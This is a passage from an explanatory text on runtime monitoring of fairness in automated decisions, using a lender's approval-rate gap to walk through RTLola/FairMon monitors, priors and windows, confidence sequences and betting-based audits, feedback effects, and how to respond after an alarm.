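The lender also has to decide which rate to monitor. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) compare a series of decisions to tosses of a coin whose bias may change. They distinguish the share of heads so far, the average bias so far and the coin's current bias. The lender's requirement covers one quarter's applications, so it concerns the share of heads, which the monitor can calculate by counting decisions. To act earlier, or to find out whether group B's chances have really fallen, the lender needs the current bias, which it can only estimate.

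### Writing the requirement as a monitor

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a monitoring tool that uses RTLola, a language for describing what a monitor should calculate. In RTLola, the loan requirement could look like this:

```
input approved : Bool
input group_a : Bool

output rate_a @1d := approved.prob(given: group_a, over: 90d)
output rate_b @1d := approved.prob(given: ¬group_a, over: 90d)

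trigger abs(rate_a - rate_b) > 0.10
```

The input streams carry values from the lending system that show whether the lender approved each applicant and whether the applicant belongs to group A. The output streams hold values that the monitor calculates from other streams, in this case each group's approval rate over the last 90 days, calculated once a day. The operator `prob(given: ...)` is a conditional probability, so `rate_a` estimates P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A). The trigger produces a warning whenever its condition is true. FairMon also plots the rates over time and marks each warning with a red bar.

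Earlier versions of RTLola had no probability operator, and comparing error rates between two groups took at least five output streams. The comparison now takes one line, which makes it easier for a requirement's owner to check that the monitor matches the requirement.

In the first days after release, two or three decisions can move a rate by many points. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, deal with this by starting from a prior, an initial guess at the rate:

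estimate = (approvals + γκ) / (applicants + κ)

Here γ is the prior and κ is its weight. The formula in effect adds κ imaginary applicants, of whom a share γ got loans. Suppose the lender sets γ to 0.42 and κ to 50, and approves two of the first ten applicants from group B. The raw rate is 20%, but the estimate is (2 + 21)/(10 + 50), or 38%. After 400 applicants and 144 approvals, the prior has little effect, and the estimate is 36.7%, close to the raw rate of 36%.

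That reassurance applies only to a monitor that uses the whole history. In a short window, the number of real applicants stops growing, so the prior's influence never fades. With a 30-day window, the lender would have about 200 applicants from group A and 133 from group B. If it used a prior of 0.46 for both groups with a weight of 100, the estimated rates would be about 48.7% and 40.3%. The gap would appear to be about 8 points instead of 14, and the monitor would usually give no warning.

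Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing the weight and the tolerance by simulation. For a simulated company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women, a monitor with a ten-point tolerance gave constant warnings from about the 85th time step. It gave none for a company that hired 50% of each. They also simulated the allocation of university seminar places, with 2,000 scenarios of 100 applicants for each method. Random allocation caused about six times as many warnings as a method designed to equalize acceptance rates when the weight was 30, and 187 times as many when it was 80. Random allocation favours neither sex, so those warnings concerned gaps that arose by chance. They are false alarms if the requirement is about applicants' probability of getting a place, but not if it is about who actually got one.

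### Late outcomes in the COMPAS data

The 2025 study also replayed the COMPAS records as if they were arriving live. The monitor compared true and false positive rates between groups, with a tolerance of ten points, a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 100. It counted a score above 6 as high risk.

A fairness monitor run on COMPAS data gave no verdict for the first two years. COMPAS predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years, so a high-risk label can't be called a false positive until two years have passed without a new offence. Once outcomes became available, the monitor took less than a month to find that the gap between Black and white defendants exceeded the tolerance, and the gap stayed well above it. Baumeister and colleagues argue that the two-year delay matters comparatively little because such tools remain in use for a long time. But the data cover people whom COMPAS scored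 in 2013 and 2014, so every defendant in the data had already been scored by the time of the first verdict.

Bad loan outcomes tend to arrive before good ones, so counting each outcome as soon as it arrives can make early precision figures too low. Suppose 144 people in group B take out two-year loans and 20 of them will eventually default. After six months, eight have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying, so precision among the settled loans is zero. The lender would do better to compare loans of the same age, for example by the share of six-month-old loans with a missed payment in each group. This gives an earlier signal, provided that missed payments predict default equally well in both groups. The lender has to check that later against the final outcomes.

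The monitor for approval rates doesn't have this problem, since the lender's own decisions are available immediately. That is a practical reason to monitor approval rates even if the main requirement concerns error rates.

### Content-moderation decisions in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to explain their moderation decisions, and the explanations go into a public database. FairMon can read this database directly. Baumeister and colleagues used it to compare how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically in different languages during December 2025.

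For Italian and English, the daily share of automated decisions stayed above 90% all month. For German it varied widely and often dropped below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that there may be too few moderators fluent in some languages and too much reliance on automation. The weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation. But the share of automated decisions doesn't measure whether people or software make more mistakes, so we can't infer from it which language group is treated worse.

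Because this run used real decisions by a working system, it is better evidence of practicality than a simulation. It also exposed an ordinary engineering problem, slow downloads. Instagram alone submitted 5.5 million records on one day in November 2025, and downloading them took nearly two hours. Querying the database for only the 378,000 relevant records reduced this to eight minutes.

### Estimates with an error bound

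The triggers in these examples compare an estimate with a tolerance without calculating how far chance could have moved the estimate. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update both an estimate and its margin of error after every decision.

The monitor treats the system as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In lending, an applicant from one of the groups arrives, the lender approves or refuses the loan, the borrower repays or defaults, and the next applicant arrives. The monitor doesn't need the values of these probabilities or access to the model's internals, but the probabilities must stay fixed and the process must keep returning to every state.

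To estimate the approval gap, the monitor can pair the first applicant from group A with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on. A pair counts as +1 if only the applicant from group A gets a loan, −1 if only the applicant from group B does, and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is the estimated gap. With t pairs and an error probability of δ, the margin is:

√(2 ln(2/δ) / t)

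After 400 pairs, the 95% margin is 13.6 points, so a gap of 14 points is only just distinguishable from zero. The margin is about twice as wide as in the usual confidence interval because it holds for any number of pairs and any approval rates. In simulations of lending and college admissions, updates took between 13 and 54 millionths of a second on average.

The method becomes far less practical if the monitor can't observe everything that affects the next decision. Suppose a process alternates between two coins, tossing each for a long time, and one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Heads and tails balance in the long run, but a monitor that treated the tosses as independent would soon report a strong bias. Something similar could happen if one strict loan officer handled every application for months. To avoid such mistakes, the monitor needs an upper limit on the mixing time,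 which measures how long the starting state noticeably affects the process. In a lending simulation with hidden credit scores and a cautious limit, Henzinger and colleagues calculated that reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 10¹² observations, or 250 million years at 1,000 applications a quarter.

### Why looking every day causes false alarms

Group B's approval rate fell by six points. If the true rate were still 42%, the standard error after 400 decisions would be √(0.42 × 0.58/400), or about 2.5 points, so the drop is about 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least this large in either direction about 1.5% of the time. If the lender had planned a single check at the end of the quarter, it could reasonably conclude that the rate had changed.

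This comparison treats 42% as a fixed benchmark. If the lender instead treats it as an estimate from the 400 applications in the earlier test, both figures are uncertain and the drop is only 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant.

Daily checks weaken the evidence further, even against a fixed benchmark, because each check adds a chance of a false alarm (the multiple-comparisons problem). If the true rate never changed, a monitor that checked on each of the quarter's 65 working days and warned at 1.96 standard errors would give at least one false alarm in about a third of quarters. Even with only ten evenly spaced checks, the threshold would have to be about 2.56 standard errors to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the observed drop is smaller than that.

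Henzinger and colleagues prove, for a fair coin, that a monitor that recalculates a standard 95% interval forever is certain to produce one that misses the true value at some point. This is true even though the interval at any particular moment contains the true value with at least 95% probability.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each decision, constructed so that there is, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The lender can then check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

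Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain the idea through an imaginary gambler who doubts that a system is fair. She starts with $1 and bets on one pair of applicants at a time, one from each group. Her money is multiplied by:

1 + λ(Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B)

She can base the stake λ on earlier decisions, but she has to choose it before seeing the next pair. With a stake of 0.25, she gains 25% when only the applicant from group A gets a loan and loses 25% when only the applicant from group B does. If the approval rates are equal, her gains and losses balance on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that she ever reaches $20 to one in 20. A monitor that warns at $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of ever giving a false alarm.

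With approval rates of 50% and 36%, the gambler would typically need about 150 pairs to show that the gap isn't zero. But the lender allows a gap of ten points. Chugg and colleagues also cover requirements with a tolerance. One way to include the tolerance is to subtract 0.10 from the difference in each bet. Even with the best fixed stake, the gambler would then need about 1,800 pairs, which would take the lender four and a half quarters to collect.

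The same kind of bet produces a confidence sequence for a single rate. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on checking dataset labels, describes the construction. For each candidate value, one gambler bets that the true rate is higher and another bets that it is lower. The interval contains every candidate for which neither gambler's money has ever reached 2/α dollars, where α is the permitted error probability ($40 when α is 5%).

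Suppose a gambler bets that group B's approval rate is below 42%. With a stake of 0.25, her money is multiplied by 0.855 after each approval and by 1.105 after each refusal. After 144 approvals and 256 refusals she has about $20, so 42% remains in the interval. Doubling the stake would have left her with only 60 cents, because she would have lost too much on each approval. Practical methods therefore adjust the stake as data arrive.

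Cano and colleagues give simple formulas for a constant rate. After t decisions, the margins are:

- **For one planned look:** √(ln(2/δ) / (2t))
- **For every look:** √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

The table applies the different methods to group B. Its last column assumes that the observed rate stays at 36%.

| Method | Valid for | Margin after 400 decisions | Decisions needed to rule out 42% |
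|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 95% interval | One planned look | 4.7 points | 250 |
| Cano and colleagues, one look | One planned look | 6.8 points | 510 |
| Betting with a stake of 0.25 | Every look | About 6.6 points | 490 |
| Cano and colleagues, every look | Every look | 14.6 points | 2,540 |

The betting method does well here partly because a stake of 0.25 happens to suit a six-point drop. The simple formula doesn't require choosing a stake, but the lender would wait more than a year and a half for a result. Continuous monitoring can therefore work with little more data than a single check, although a poor method can require far more.

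### Window length, delay and false alarms

A monitor that covers the whole history reacts more slowly as that history grows. Suppose group B's rate was 42% for three years (4,800 decisions) and then fell to 36%. The average over the whole history would take another 15 years to fall below 37%.

A window excludes old decisions, but a short window contains too few decisions to give a reliable rate. Suppose the lender wants a warning when group B's rate in the window falls more than five percentage points below 42%.

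| Window | Decisions on group B | False alarms at a single look | Time for the average to reach the warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 133 | 12% | 25 days |
| One quarter | 400 | 2% | 2.5 months |
| One year | 1,600 | Less than 0.01% | 10 months |

The delay arises because the window still contains decisions from before the change. A six-point drop lowers the window's average by five points only once five-sixths of its decisions come from after the change. The false-alarm rates are for a single check, so checking daily would raise them.

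No window length avoids this trade-off, but the lender can use two. It could inspect the data when the monthly window raises an alarm, and consider changing the classifier only when the quarterly one does. The lender could also restart a confidence sequence each quarter, so that old decisions don't dilute new ones. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each quarter, it should expect at most about one every five years.

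Regular patterns in the data also affect the choice of window length. On the Google Play Store data, a one-day window could trigger a warning about German every weekend, whereas a seven-day window always contains one full week.

### Decisions that change later applicants

A lender's decisions affect the people who apply to it later. Repaying a loan raises a person's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. If a bank tries to help a disadvantaged group by lending to members who are likely to default, it can lower the group's average score.

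A fairness monitor that assumes fixed probabilities can't follow changes in a group's average. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built one that can, provided it has a change function, a rule for how each event shifts that average. In their lending example, each repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and each default lowers it by one, within the limits of the scale, so the average score in a group of N people moves by 1/N.

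The monitor uses this rule to make scores from different times comparable. Suppose repaid loans have raised a group's average by 0.4 points since monitoring began. To estimate the original average, the monitor counts a score of 5 today as 4.6. It then averages the adjusted scores and adds 0.4 to get the current average. It does this for each group and reports the difference between the groups' averages with a margin of error.

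In simulations, the gap in credit scores between groups was eventually smaller with a bank that only maximized its own returns than with a bank that also tried to satisfy equal opportunity. The monitor tracked both gaps without any information about either bank's policy.

The change function is a strong assumption because it has to account for every change in the average, although Henzinger and colleagues describe its technical conditions as mild. If a recession lowered everyone's scores, the monitor would keep adding and subtracting its single points and could report a narrow interval around the wrong value. The monitor's margin also holds only for one moment at a time, so checking it every day causes the same problem as before.

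Feedback can also shrink a gap without making decisions fairer. Suppose 100 of the people in group B whom the lender would have refused don't apply. The lender now approves 144 of 300 applicants, or 48%, and the gap shrinks from 14 points to two. The monitor would report a large improvement. Henzinger and colleagues describe a similar process with voice assistants, which work less well for non-native speakers of English. If those users leave, the company collects less of their speech, and the service may get even worse for them. The lender should therefore monitor the number of applicants from each group as well as the number it approves.

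### When the applicants have changed

The drop in group B's approval rate could mean that the system treats the same people differently, or that different people are applying. Suppose the lender divides group B's applicants by income:

| Approved in group B | Before | If the applicants changed | If the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 132 of 220 (60%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 114 of 220 (52%) |
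| Lower income | 36 of 180 (20%) | 48 of 240 (20%) | 30 of 180 (17%) |
| Total | 168 of 400 (42%) | 144 of 400 (36%) | 144 of 400 (36%) |

A monitor of overall approval rates gives the same result in the last two columns. In the first, people with a given income have the same chance of approval as before, but fewer applicants have higher incomes. In the second, people at both income levels are less likely to be approved. That can happen without a new model, such as when a software update miscalculates some people's income.

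The requirement limits the gap in approval rates, and a 14-point gap breaks it whatever the cause. The warning is therefore correct even if only the applicants have changed. But in that case the model's behaviour is the same as before, so retraining it to undo a change in behaviour would be pointless.

### After an alarm

Working from outside, Baumeister and colleagues examined old COMPAS records and publicly available moderation decisions. Henzinger and colleagues used simulations, and Chugg and colleagues used benchmark data on credit, income and insurance. These studies show that monitors can detect gaps, but not what happens after an alarm inside a working organization, including whether anyone repairs the system sooner. The lender has to plan its response to alarms without that evidence.

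The first step is to find the cause, and the quickest check is to rerun the 1,000 applications from the original test. If the decisions are the same, the cause probably comes from the new applicants or from how their data reach the model. If some decisions differ, an engineer can compare the software versions to find what changed. Someone should also check the monitor's own data, since a new form that left many people's group blank could create a gap or hide one.

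People continue to apply while the lender diagnoses the cause of the alarm, so it needs a fallback chosen in advance. The usual fallback is to return to the previous model, but that would not help here because the unrepaired classifier also approved only 36% of group B. The lender could instead have a loan officer review every refused application that scored just below the cut-off, regardless of the applicant's group. It would then have to monitor the officers' decisions as well.

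Cano and colleagues describe an automatic fallback called an enforcer, which keeps a measure within a target range by overriding decisions. For the loan classifier, an enforcer could reduce the gap to ten points by approving 16 more people in group B. But the methods they survey need the underlying probabilities in advance, which a lender doesn't have. Decisions would also depend on the applicant's group and the running totals when they applied, so two identical applications could get different decisions.

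Once the engineer finds the cause, the team should update the tests to cover it. If the software miscalculated weekly wages, the team should add an application with weekly wages to the regression tests, along with the decision it should have received. If the gap appeared only among applicants from a new region, the next test set should include enough applicants from that region.

Sometimes the alarm shows that the requirement needs to be reconsidered. If incomes in group B have fallen, the head of consumer lending may decide to compare only people with similar incomes, or may keep the original limit because the lender wants to serve both groups equally. If applications from group B have fallen by a quarter, the requirement may also need a limit on such declines.
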